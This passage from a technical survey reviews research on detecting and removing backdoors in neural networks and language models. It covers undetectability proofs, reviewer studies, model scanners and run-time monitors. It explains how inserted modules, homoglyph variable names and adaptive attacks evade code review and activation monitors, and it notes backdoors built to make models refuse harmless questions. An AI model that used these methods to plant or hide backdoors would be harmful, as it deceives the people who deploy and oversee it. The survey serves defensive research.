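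This result comes closest to showing that someone reading the graph could miss an inserted component, but it requires honest suppliers to deliver unreadable networks too. A buyer can avoid the problem by insisting on a readable network. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

| Result | Models covered | What the tester sees | Assumption behind undetectability |
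|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, signatures | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer of random features | Everything | Lattice problems, or finding a faint pattern, are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks that every supplier obfuscates | Everything | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
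| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Everything | None |

Two more papers, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), extend the approach to pre-trained image classifiers, which are closer to what people download. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this work relies on different assumptions and on weaker forms of undetectability, either computational or empirical.

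### What poisoning can't hide

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who only poisons training labels can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and labels the training examples accordingly. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn from those examples. If training does learn the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

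Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which someone checking a newly downloaded model rarely has. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. But it shows that an attacker who wants a trigger rule that nobody can reconstruct must insert it another way, such as through the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, or an added component like the signature checker.

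### Hidden networks and worst cases

Guo and colleagues prove a different kind of result about their TrojanNet, in which a secret key shuffles a network's weights to reveal a second network. They assume an inspector who knows the suspected secret task, has labelled data for it, and wants to know whether any rearrangement of the weights would bring the average error on that task below a threshold L.

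They prove that this problem is NP-complete for two measures of error in regression and two in classification. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can answer correctly for every network and dataset. But NP-completeness describes only the hardest cases, and the networks people actually train might be much easier to check. Cryptographic proofs require problems that are hard in typical, randomly chosen cases.

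An inspector might also find clues in the network's normalisation values. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the network stored a separate set of these values for each key, and they acknowledge that the extra sets could easily reveal the hidden tasks. They suggest other kinds of normalisation that would avoid this.

An inspector who could solve the search problem might still flag clean networks. Guo and colleagues found that many networks trained only on the public task could also do well on a secret task after the right rearrangement. To avoid these false alarms, the inspector would need to set L very close to the lowest achievable error. The theorem also doesn't directly cover backdoors with a trigger in the input, because a key activates the hidden network.

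### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

The 2022 paper had already proposed one method, which adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, that change has little effect on the average. But the defender has to know how large the change might be, and more noise makes the model less accurate. The 2024 paper points out that an attacker can also defeat the method by making the model give wrong answers throughout the region around a chosen input.

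Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore query the model at random inputs instead of nearby ones. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. With n = 10, x = 3, y = 4 and u = 6, the first two results are 9 and 8, and their sum is 17, or 7 modulo 10. All three steps are correct in at least 55% of attempts, so the user can repeat this with different values of u and take the most common answer, which is almost always right, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

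They prove that similar methods work for three kinds of task:

- For tasks where the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at both, and extends the line to estimate the answer. The defender repeats this and takes the median.
- For tasks close to a polynomial function, a related method works, but errors grow rapidly with the polynomial's degree.
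- For tasks with yes-or-no inputs that are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, the defender can build a complete clean model. This class includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of the inputs.

The linear method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables. Its main drawback is reduced accuracy. In the basic version, the guaranteed error bound is 20 times the number of variables multiplied by the original model's error. If a model with 100 variables is accurate to within 0.001 on most inputs, the corrected answer is guaranteed only to within 2. A refined version reduces this growth in the error bound if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

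These methods only query the model, so they work the same way on poisoned weights, an inserted module or a provably undetectable backdoor. The defender needs to check that the model is accurate on average, but doesn't have to trust it in any other way. However, the proofs require the task to have one of these simple forms and the inputs to follow a known distribution, such as a uniform one. They don't cover ordinary image classifiers or language models.

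### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who can read the whole model and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
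3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, its chance of winning depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The best guaranteed chance is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor, and never falls below one half, so a rarer backdoor (smaller ε) is easier to defend against. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. A rare backdoor will probably not affect any of the random inputs, so the new function will give the original answer. The defender repeats this and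 takes a vote.

The general version of this method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can compute anything these circuits can, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence of this kind will work for every network.

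Decision trees with uniformly random inputs allow a faster defence that reads the model's structure. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender counts how many it asks before giving its answer, because a backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to sit at the end of a long branch. If the branch has 20 questions, only about one random input in a million will reach the end. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

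The same idea is harder to apply to logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a backdoored formula in which every part regularly receives every possible combination of inputs, so no part looks unusual when the trigger arrives. A simpler version of the formula would have an obviously rare part, so they suggest a defender might need to rewrite the formula first.

The game also makes the attacker's task harder than it may be in reality. The attacker in the game has to accept a random trigger, while most of the attackers described earlier choose their own. Christiano and colleagues include this restriction because inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy without it.

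### What a robustness certificate covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof instead of tests. For a classifier, the usual goal is a robustness certificate, which proves that every input within a certain distance of a given input x gets the same label as x. For an image of a handwritten digit, the certificate might cover every image whose pixels each differ in brightness from the original by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

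A certificate of this kind can rule out a faint trigger on the images someone has verified, but not a black-and-white patch, which changes some pixels by far more than 0.1.

The undetectability results also limit robustness certification. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a training method that always produces perfectly robust models. If an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in those models, an efficient verifier that certifies the honestly trained ones will certify the backdoored ones almost as often, even though a small change to any input can fool them. A verifier that never issues a false certificate would have to reject nearly all the honestly trained models too, or take too long to be useful.

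*No Soundness in the Real World* shows a more immediate problem. Verifiers prove things about an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because adding 1 to 2⁵³ has no effect, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

In the paper, neurons added to a digit classifier use such differences to detect the computing environment. The network is 98.11% accurate in some environments and 0.11% accurate in others. The backdoor responds to the hardware, software or settings instead of a pattern in the input. On one setup, the network fails when it processes one image at a time but works normally when it processes ten.

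The paper tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, using four versions of the backdoor. All ten configurations missed the version that detects numerical precision. Of the three versions that detect the order of operations, all ten caught the easiest, six missed a harder one, and all ten missed the hardest. The hardest version didn't activate in any of the eight environments tested, but a different order of operations could activate it.

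An inspector might still find these backdoors by noticing the added neurons' very large weights. But a certificate by itself would give a user false confidence. A reliable verifier would have to follow the exact precision, rounding and order of operations of the computer that runs the network. This is possible if those details never change, but many systems vary the order of operations from one run to the next.

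## Can reviewers and scanners find an inserted part?

Reading a model's structure can reveal an inserted part only if the reader notices that it doesn't belong. Two research groups have asked people to look for architectural backdoors in code, and most of the reviewers missed them. Security companies also run scanners that flag suspicious structures, but it is hard to know how many of the flagged models contain a backdoor.

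### Two minutes per file

Langford and colleagues built twelve kinds of architectural backdoor from fixed operations with no learned weights. They trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random seed, and the resulting weights were identical bit for bit. The code does differ, but ten of the twelve kinds added only 6 to 22 lines to a model's definition.

To find out whether people would notice such code, they recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate student and five PhD candidates. In the first part of the study, participants compared pairs of models without knowing that any might contain a backdoor. They had one minute to read each model's code, then said which they preferred. In 36 of these comparisons, one model had a backdoor, and participants chose it 12 times. They mostly gave reasons such as familiarity, simplicity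 and coding style. The few who remarked on the inserted code quickly dismissed it, so the 24 choices of the clean model probably had little to do with security.

In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor does and warned that the files might contain one. Participants had two minutes per file to point out anything suspicious.

| File | Reviews | Found the backdoor | Suspected a harmless part |
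|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All six backdoored files | 30 | 11 | 17 |
| Eight clean files | 25 | – | 10 |

Student reviewers found the backdoor in 11 of 30 reviews, or 37%. They had little confidence in about half of their correct answers. Childress and colleagues incorrectly cite the 37% figure as the share of "professional reviewers" who noticed the inserted part. Langford and colleagues also give the result as 10 out of 55, which doesn't match the rows of their own table and includes 25 reviews of files with no backdoor.

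Success varied widely between files. Eight of the 11 successes came from EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, while reviewers of the other four files succeeded only 3 times in 19. In GoogLeNet, the inserted part reads the network's own output instead of the image, so tracing connections from the image would not have revealed a separate path. In the Swin Transformer file, several variable names look like the letter x but are characters from other alphabets. The code editor displayed them slightly differently and showed a warning, but only one of six reviewers found the backdoor. An automatic search for unusual characters would have located these names immediately.

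Warned reviewers also raised false alarms, suspecting a harmless part in 40% of the reviews of clean files. They most often suspected standard code that downloads trained weights from a link, followed by code that rescales images using fixed numbers. Langford and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit either one, so these suspicions were reasonable.

A reviewer who suspects the wrong part may still send the right file for closer inspection. If any suspicion counts as a flag, the table implies that reviewers flagged at least 18 of the 30 backdoored files (60%) and 10 of the 25 clean ones (40%). At these rates, in a repository of 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, reviewers would flag about 6 backdoored models and about 400 clean ones.

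These percentages are rough because Langford and colleagues covered many architectures with few participants, and they describe the results as anecdotal. Two minutes is also little time for a file that may run to hundreds or thousands of lines.

In January 2024, the researchers also gave the six backdoored files to two chatbots. GPT-3.5 found almost nothing. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, identified half of the backdoors when asked whether anything was suspicious, but it often flagged harmless parts too. The researchers didn't report a test on clean files, so Bard's false positive rate is unknown. Both chatbots are far weaker than current ones, so the results are a poor guide to what a language model would find today.

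### Four files and a longer look

Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with larger models and more experienced reviewers. Their 14 participants were a master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. Each received four files, a clean and a backdoored version of the code for each of two models that process images and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The inserted code changed about 1% to 1.5% of each backdoored file and matched the style of the surrounding code.

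The 14 participants first had 15 minutes to read the files and choose the version of each model they preferred. Nobody had told them about backdoors, and none of them raised a security concern. Eight preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. Some liked how the code was organised or thought it had extra features.

The researchers then warned the participants that the files might contain a backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them another five minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP, a success rate of one in 28 attempts, or about 4%. Several participants marked ordinary parts of the models instead.

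| | Langford and colleagues | Briglia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 11 | 14 |
| Time after the warning | 2 minutes per file | 5 minutes for four files |
| Backdoors found | 11 of 30 reviews | 1 of 28 chances |

It isn't clear why the second group did so much worse. The models were more complicated, and the group had less time per file after the warning, although they had already spent 15 minutes with the files. But success in the earlier study ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the file, so the choice of two particular backdoors could explain much of the difference.

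Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to estimate a general detection rate. Their task was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because they gave participants the relevant files, which a defender would normally have to find in a repository or among the packages that a project installs. Users often have to give the loading software permission to run a model's own architecture code, but this request is a weak warning because models from Microsoft and Salesforce require the same permission.

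The task was harder than a real audit in other ways. A professional auditor would have more than five minutes and could run the model, trace its connections or ask the supplier about an unfamiliar part. Participants also had two versions of each model but didn't know which was clean, and the study protocol doesn't mention a tool for comparing them. A line-by-line comparison should have led them straight to the inserted code.

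Briglia and colleagues concluded that reading files one by one is unreliable without dedicated tools, and built a detector that monitors a model's hidden layers as the model runs.

### Giving the reader less to inspect

Langford and colleagues suggest several ways to make the search easier. For a backdoor that must survive retraining, a reviewer can trace the raw input, the final output and the features from any layer that never changes during training, and ignore most of the remaining code. This would lead the reviewer to the output-reading backdoor in GoogLeNet as well as to designs that read the image.

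They also recommend inspecting the computational graph after all compiler optimisations, since a separate path may be easier to see in a diagram than in code. But some diagram tools, such as Torchviz, show only parts with learned parameters, so most of their backdoors would not appear. Even a complete diagram can be hard to read. They point out that a harmless section in the graph of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor.

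A scanner that searches for known trigger recognisers would be easy to evade. Langford and colleagues found 1,067 ways to build the same basic logic function using only four operations at a time, and the number grows quickly as more operations are allowed. They suggest instead banning a broader pattern of several consecutive operations without learned weights. Some legitimate designs contain this pattern, so the defender would need a list of exceptions.

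If inspection fails, a defender may still be able to disable the backdoor. Langford and colleagues added one small learned layer before the model and another after it. The first layer changes the input before it reaches the recogniser, so the attacker's pattern may no longer match. They report that this disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy. However, the inserted part remains in the model, and some other input might still activate it.

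### What a scanner's warning means

Protect AI, a security company, scans models in the Hugging Face repository with a tool called Guardian, which has a rule for architectural backdoors in ONNX files. Protect AI's *Understanding Model Threats* describes such a backdoor as typically "a parallel path from model input to model output" that normal inputs don't activate. It advises users to inspect a flagged model in Netron, a program that draws computational graphs, or to contact the model's creator. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* describes a similar category, which includes hidden layers and paths that run only under certain conditions.

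The rule resembles the one Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested. Like any search for unusual connections, it can flag harmless models. If it covers only paths that start at the input, it would also probably miss the GoogLeNet backdoor.

Writers on this subject often quote a much larger set of findings from Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025). It reports that by April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. These include every kind of problem the scanner looks for, such as files that can run malicious code when opened. Protect AI gives no separate count for architectural backdoors.

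In their introduction, Childress and colleagues describe the 352,000 issues as structures that resemble architectural backdoors, but the original figures don't support that description. They later say they regard the flagged branches as suspicious rather than confirmed, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger them. This fits the evidence better than their statement elsewhere in the survey that Protect AI's findings are "the first confirmed examples" of backdoors inserted during model export.

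Some of the flagged models look more like false alarms than attacks. Childress and colleagues mention a file named SoccerTwos, and the scan database that Palo Alto Networks now hosts lists similar cases in *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*. All three names refer to environments for training game-playing agents. Different people could easily have exported such models with the same software, which may produce the path that the rule flags. The rule was still in use in July 2026, when it marked an NVIDIA model as suspicious (Palo Alto Networks, *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*).

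In *security warning on model.onnx*, a user named hugging-joe asked Minish Lab about a warning on one of its language models. The developers replied publicly that they believed it was a false positive, probably caused by the model's unconventional way of processing its input, and linked to their export code so that others could check it. Their explanation is plausible, but they were judging their own model. An independent reviewer could export the model again from that code and compare the result with the flagged file.

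Someone would have to test the rule on models already known to be clean or backdoored to learn how reliable it is. Protect AI reports no such test in either of its accounts. In the 2025 update, the company said it was still working to reduce both false positives and false negatives.

### A scanner that calls nothing clean

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a language-model scanner that can work without a trusted copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger. It tries rare and special tokens (the units of text that a language model reads) as possible triggers and records how the model's activations respond. It also places these tokens in ordinary chat prompts and searches the answers for requests to start a program, download a file or take similar actions. The scanner doesn't carry out these requests.

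The scanner then gives one of three verdicts. It labels a model "backdoored" if a token produces a clearly dangerous request, "suspicious" if there is weaker evidence, and "clean" if there is none. Tanveer reports these results for 22 models:

| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models with backdoors | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A "suspicious" verdict is of little use, because the scanner gave it to every clean model. Rare tokens often cause unusual activations in ordinary models, and the scanner counts these as weak evidence. The "backdoored" verdict is much more informative, since the scanner gave it to four of the five backdoored models and none of the clean ones. It also comes with evidence an investigator can check. For one altered version of Llama 3.1, the scanner found six tokens that each made the model output a request to open a calculator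 program.

These numbers probably overstate how well the scanner would do on new models, because Tanveer refined its rules using the same models it was tested on. An earlier version had raised false alarms over harmless text, including a tutorial on encoding data. Some of the backdoored models were also closely related. Even without these problems, zero false alarms among 17 independent clean models would be consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence.

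The study covers only backdoors made by editing a language model's existing weights, so it doesn't show whether the scanner would find an inserted module. In principle, the search for dangerous requests could find either kind of backdoor, because it depends on how the model behaves and not on where the backdoor is. But the scanner would have to try the right token, and the model's output would have to look like a dangerous request. Briglia and colleagues used common words such as "image" and "car" as triggers and made the models refuse harmless questions or name the wrong brand of car. A scanner that tries rare tokens and looks for requests to run programs would probably not label those models "backdoored".

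### Reading with a trusted copy

In both user studies, people often missed an inserted part when they had only a few minutes and no trusted copy to compare against. The studies don't show how well the same people would do with a trusted copy and a tool that highlights every difference. In the study by Briglia and colleagues, such a comparison would have cut the code they had to judge by about 99%.

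Tanveer's results show how much a reference copy of the original model can help in detecting edited weights. One backdoor changed about 0.0002% of the parameters of Phi-2, a small language model. On eight test prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position. But when Tanveer subtracted the original weights from the altered ones, the largest change in any row of weights was 226 standard deviations above the average.

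However, the weight comparison couldn't reveal the purpose of a change. In another test, Tanveer compared three altered models with the original model they all came from. Two had backdoors, and the third had only received harmless extra training. The comparison flagged all three.

Reviewers who compare structures could face the same problem, because developers and export tools also make harmless changes. A useful experiment would give some reviewers a trusted copy and a comparison tool, and give others only the delivered model. It would include models with harmless changes as well as backdoors. If the backdoor were the only difference in every file, reviewers could succeed by pointing to whatever the tool highlighted, without understanding what the highlighted part did.

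## Does the module give itself away when the trigger arrives?

Even if reviewers overlook an inserted module, it must still change the model's answer when the trigger arrives. The module hardly affects the calculation on clean inputs, so testing on them reveals little. On a triggered input, at least one value in the model must differ from what the host alone would produce. Several detectors look for this difference by checking each input while the model is in use.

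The trigger can sharply raise the model's confidence. With the merging layer that Tang and colleagues describe, the top probability rises from at most about 32% on a clean traffic sign to about 95% once the module detects its trigger, and from about 2% to 52% on an ImageNet photograph. A defender who logged the model's confidence would see triggered inputs stand out. But an attacker can avoid this jump by merging the outputs differently, so a defender needs tests that don't rely on it.

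### Mixing the input with other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that most triggers work on any image. Its detector blends the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. If the input is a clean photograph of a stop sign, blending makes the model's predictions uncertain. If the input contains a trigger, the trigger should still work after blending, so the model should confidently predict the attacker's label every time.

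The detector measures uncertainty by entropy, averaged over the blends:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives label i on blend n. A blend that gets 99% for one label and 1% for another has an entropy of 0.08, and an even split between two labels has an entropy of 1. The detector flags an input if H is unusually low. The defender measures H on clean images and sets the threshold so that only, say, 1% of them fall below it. The defender doesn't need triggered examples or access to the weights to do this.

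Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on backdoors trained into image classifiers, using 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each test. With the false positive rate set to 1%, it missed none of the triggered traffic signs or CIFAR-10 photographs, and 1.85% of the handwritten digits with a small square trigger. It also worked when ten triggers led to ten different labels, which can defeat Neural Cleanse because that method looks for one odd label. STRIP checks each input separately. On traffic signs, ten blends per input were enough. The check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the prediction itself.

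The method fails if the trigger doesn't work on most inputs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work against a trigger that is effective only on certain classes. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022) reports that STRIP missed most triggered images in two attacks whose triggers vary from image to image. The trigger's position matters too. According to *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), STRIP works when the trigger sits in a corner, or at least doesn't overlap the main content too much.

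An inserted module can also break the assumption if blending destroys its trigger. Tang and colleagues' module responds only to exact patterns of dark and light pixels. If a blend gives both images equal weight, a trigger pixel turns grey wherever it is dark and the other image is light, or the reverse. The module would then probably output zero, the host's predictions would be as uncertain as for any other blend, and STRIP would pass the input as clean.

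When Pang and colleagues ran this test at a false positive rate of 5%, STRIP caught only 10% of the inputs that triggered the module. This result fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because STRIP also caught only 7% of the triggers from ordinary poisoning, which Gao and colleagues had detected almost perfectly. Something in the setup seems to have weakened STRIP against both.

The method should work better on text. A version for text replaces some of the words instead of blending, which usually leaves a trigger word intact. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) reports that this version missed fewer than 2% of triggered texts at a false positive rate of 3%. That test used trained backdoors, but the assumption should also hold for the steering backdoor of Briglia and colleagues, which checks for one particular token anywhere in the prompt.

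### Finding the part of the image that decides the answer

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, look for the trigger in the image itself. Their detector works in four steps:

1. It computes a heatmap of the regions that led to the model's answer, using a technique called Grad-CAM, and removes regions that also support other plausible labels.
2. It pastes the remaining region onto 100 clean images and counts how many of them now get the same answer.
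3. It fills the region with random noise, pastes that onto the same images, and records how confident the model remains.
4. It flags the input if the region changes many answers while noise of the same shape does little harm.

The noise shows whether the region changes answers because of its content or only because it covers the object. The defender sets the boundary from clean images alone.

On a face-recognition network with a backdoor in its weights, SentiNet detected 365 of 368 successful attacks and flagged one of 400 clean images. On a poisoned traffic-sign network from Gu and colleagues, it detected 114 of 134 and flagged 19 of 145 clean images. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to that network's coarser heatmaps, which included parts of the sign unrelated to the trigger. SentiNet assumes a small, contiguous trigger that works on any image. It also takes about 2.5 seconds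 per image, which Chou and colleagues consider acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for driving.

The pasting test should work well on Tang and colleagues' module, because it copies the trigger's pixels unchanged. The heatmap is the weak point. Grad-CAM measures how the output y depends on the features A in the host's last pooling layer. In the general equation, y = gh + f(1 − h), only the host's output f depends on those features, so

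∂y/∂A = (1 − h) · ∂f/∂A

When the module detects the trigger, h is 1 and the gradient is zero, so the heatmap is blank. With the merging layer that Tang and colleagues actually used, the gradient isn't zero, but it comes only from the host. The heatmap would show the parts of the input that raise the host's score for the attacker's label, and these may have nothing to do with the trigger.

A defender can locate the trigger without gradients by covering small parts of the image and checking whether the model's answer changes. In tests by Pang and colleagues, NEO, which works this way, caught over 60% of inputs containing the module's trigger, at the same 5% false positive rate.

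They also tried three ways of altering every image before the model sees it: averaging the model's answers over noisy copies, shrinking and re-enlarging the image, and rebuilding it with a second network. Each reduced the module's success rate by 88 to 90 percentage points, but reduced that of ordinary poisoning by at most 6 points. The module's precision may hide it from STRIP, but it also makes the trigger easy to destroy. A defender could also flag any image whose label changes after it is shrunk and re-enlarged, though someone would first have to measure how often that happens with clean images.

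### Watching the hidden layers

Briglia and colleagues built a detector specifically for structural insertions. In their models, each layer normally changes the direction of the hidden state (the list of numbers passed from layer to layer) only slightly. A steering vector added at one layer should change that direction abruptly.

The detector measures this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a state with only two numbers goes from (10, 1) to (10, 2). The similarity is 0.995. If the backdoor adds (0, 8) to the second state, it becomes (10, 10) and the similarity falls to 0.77. For each input, the detector records the similarities between all successive layers:

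ψ(x) = [cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_{L−1}, φ_L)]

This gives 12 numbers for BLIP, which is used here to retrieve images that match a text. For Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, Briglia and colleagues compared the states in three ways at each of 36 steps, giving 108 numbers.

They then fitted an Isolation Forest to these numbers, using only clean inputs. An Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features. Unusual points end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones, so each input's anomaly score is based on how many splits it takes to isolate it. The researchers set the alarm threshold using other clean inputs that they had kept out of the training.

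On BLIP, the detector caught 1,386 of 1,500 triggered inputs (92.4%), with a false positive rate of 9.93%. On Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and flagged 2.6% of 500 clean ones.

It can also identify the word responsible for an alert. On Qwen3-VL, the trigger word ranked as most influential in 499 of 500 cases, and removing the top-ranked word cleared the alert in 491. On BLIP, the word containing the trigger ranked first in 1,410 of 1,500 cases, and removing or correcting it cleared 1,318 alerts.

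These results compare inputs that contain the trigger with inputs that don't, so some of the signal could come from the trigger word itself. This is a particular concern for BLIP, where the trigger was a Cyrillic "о" in place of the Latin letter. A clean model would probably split such a word into unusual tokens, and its hidden states might look odd for that reason alone. Running the same inputs through a clean copy of each model would show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor.

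### The burden of false alarms

A false positive rate of 2.6%, though low for an experiment, is high for a busy service. A service that receives a million clean requests a day would get 26,000 false alerts. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 54 eight-hour shifts every day. If an attacker sent ten triggered requests that day and the detector caught them all, only about one alert in 2,600 would be real.

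The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from only 13 false alarms among 500 inputs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4.4%, or 15,000 to 44,000 false alarms a day. The table applies the same calculation to the other detectors, but it isn't a ranking, because they were tested on different models and triggers.

| Detector and task | Kind of backdoor | Triggered inputs caught | False positive rate | False alerts per million clean inputs |
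|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP, traffic signs | Trained into the weights | 100% | 1% (chosen) | 10,000 |
| SentiNet, faces | Trained into the weights | 99.2% | 0.25% | 2,500 |
| SentiNet, traffic signs | Trained into the weights | 85% | 13.1% | 131,000 |
| Hidden states, BLIP | Inserted | 92.4% | 9.93% | 99,300 |
| Hidden states, Qwen3-VL | Inserted | 100% | 2.6% | 26,000 |

Ranking the words could reduce the work. False alerts would probably rank many different words first, while an attacker who reused one trigger would produce a cluster of alerts with the same word at the top. A single triggered request would still be hard to find. The service could instead refuse every flagged request automatically, but it would refuse one clean request in 38 on Qwen3-VL and one in ten on BLIP.

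### Attackers who know about the monitor

Briglia and colleagues did not test their detector against an attacker trying to evade it. They acknowledge that such an attacker could weaken the signal by making the turn between layers less abrupt. This might also weaken the attack, but how much seems to depend on the model. In LLaVA, another model they attacked, halving the steering vector's strength cut the success rate from 98.7% to 34.6% on one set of questions. But Qwen3-VL refused every question even at the weakest strength they tried.

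The other two detectors were tested against adaptive attacks. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoored model to give clean and triggered inputs similar entropies, and the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But the entropies of clean inputs became abnormally high, so a defender who examined them would notice that something was wrong. Chou and colleagues optimised image patches to fool a network and escape the heatmap, and the patches did both only about 10% of the time. The attacker in that test controlled only the patch, but someone who inserts a module also controls the network and can keep the trigger out of the heatmap by routing it around the host's layers.

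Pang and colleagues conclude that most individual defences are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. In one of the attacks in their collection, the attacker trains a network so that clean and triggered inputs produce hidden states that are hard to tell apart. Childress and colleagues say that activation-based methods often fail when an attacker spreads the trigger logic over many layers.

Tang and colleagues' module evades a hidden-state monitor without any such adjustment. It joins the host only at the output, so the host's hidden states are the same with or without the module. The trigger's pixels pass through the host, but they affect it no more than they would affect a clean model. Briglia and colleagues' detector works because their backdoor writes into a hidden layer that the detector measures. To detect a module that joins at the output, a monitor would also have to compare the host's own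 answer with the final one.

### What an alert makes possible

None of these detectors can show that a model is clean before deployment, because they need a triggered input to respond to. A month without a real alert may mean that the model is clean, or that the attacker hasn't used the backdoor yet. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend run-time filtering and continuous monitoring in addition to checks on where a model and its data came from.

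An alert doesn't prove that there is a backdoor either, as Briglia and colleagues point out. But an alert caused by a real backdoor gives the defender an input that contains the trigger, which inspections before deployment lack. The defender can run the model on that input with and without the suspected word or patch, and compare every value in the computational graph. An inserted recogniser's output should be about 1 with the trigger and about 0 without it, wherever in the graph the attacker put it.

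## How detectors are tested and scored

Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models they already know to be clean or backdoored, so they usually build the models themselves. The measured rate depends on which models they build and how they score the detector's answers. TrojAI has published an unusually full record of both choices. Its testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for 24 rounds of detection and two rounds in which teams tried to remove backdoors.

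### Three sets of models

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In most rounds it divided the models into three sets, including a training set and a test set. It published the training set with labels so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the test set on its own servers. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran the program on a machine without internet access and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could not examine the test models by hand, which mattered because the programme's goal was to develop tools that work automatically.

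A hidden test set can still leak information through its scores. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so a team could keep the changes that raised its score, drop the others, and gradually fit its detector to the hidden models without seeing them. NIST kept a third set, the holdout, to check for this. A detector that does much better on the test set than on the holdout has probably adapted to the test set.

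The training sets shrank over time. An image-classification round in June 2020 released 1,000 models for training and tested detectors on 100 others. A language-model round in October 2024 released 11 and tested on 136, and some late rounds released only one clean model and one backdoored model. Reese and colleagues explain that the testers wanted detectors that would work on a new kind of model after a small adjustment, since a real buyer rarely has hundreds of labelled examples. In the October 2024 round, every detector had a ROC-AUC below 0.6. The shortage of examples may not be the only reason for the low scores, because the models were also much larger than in early rounds.

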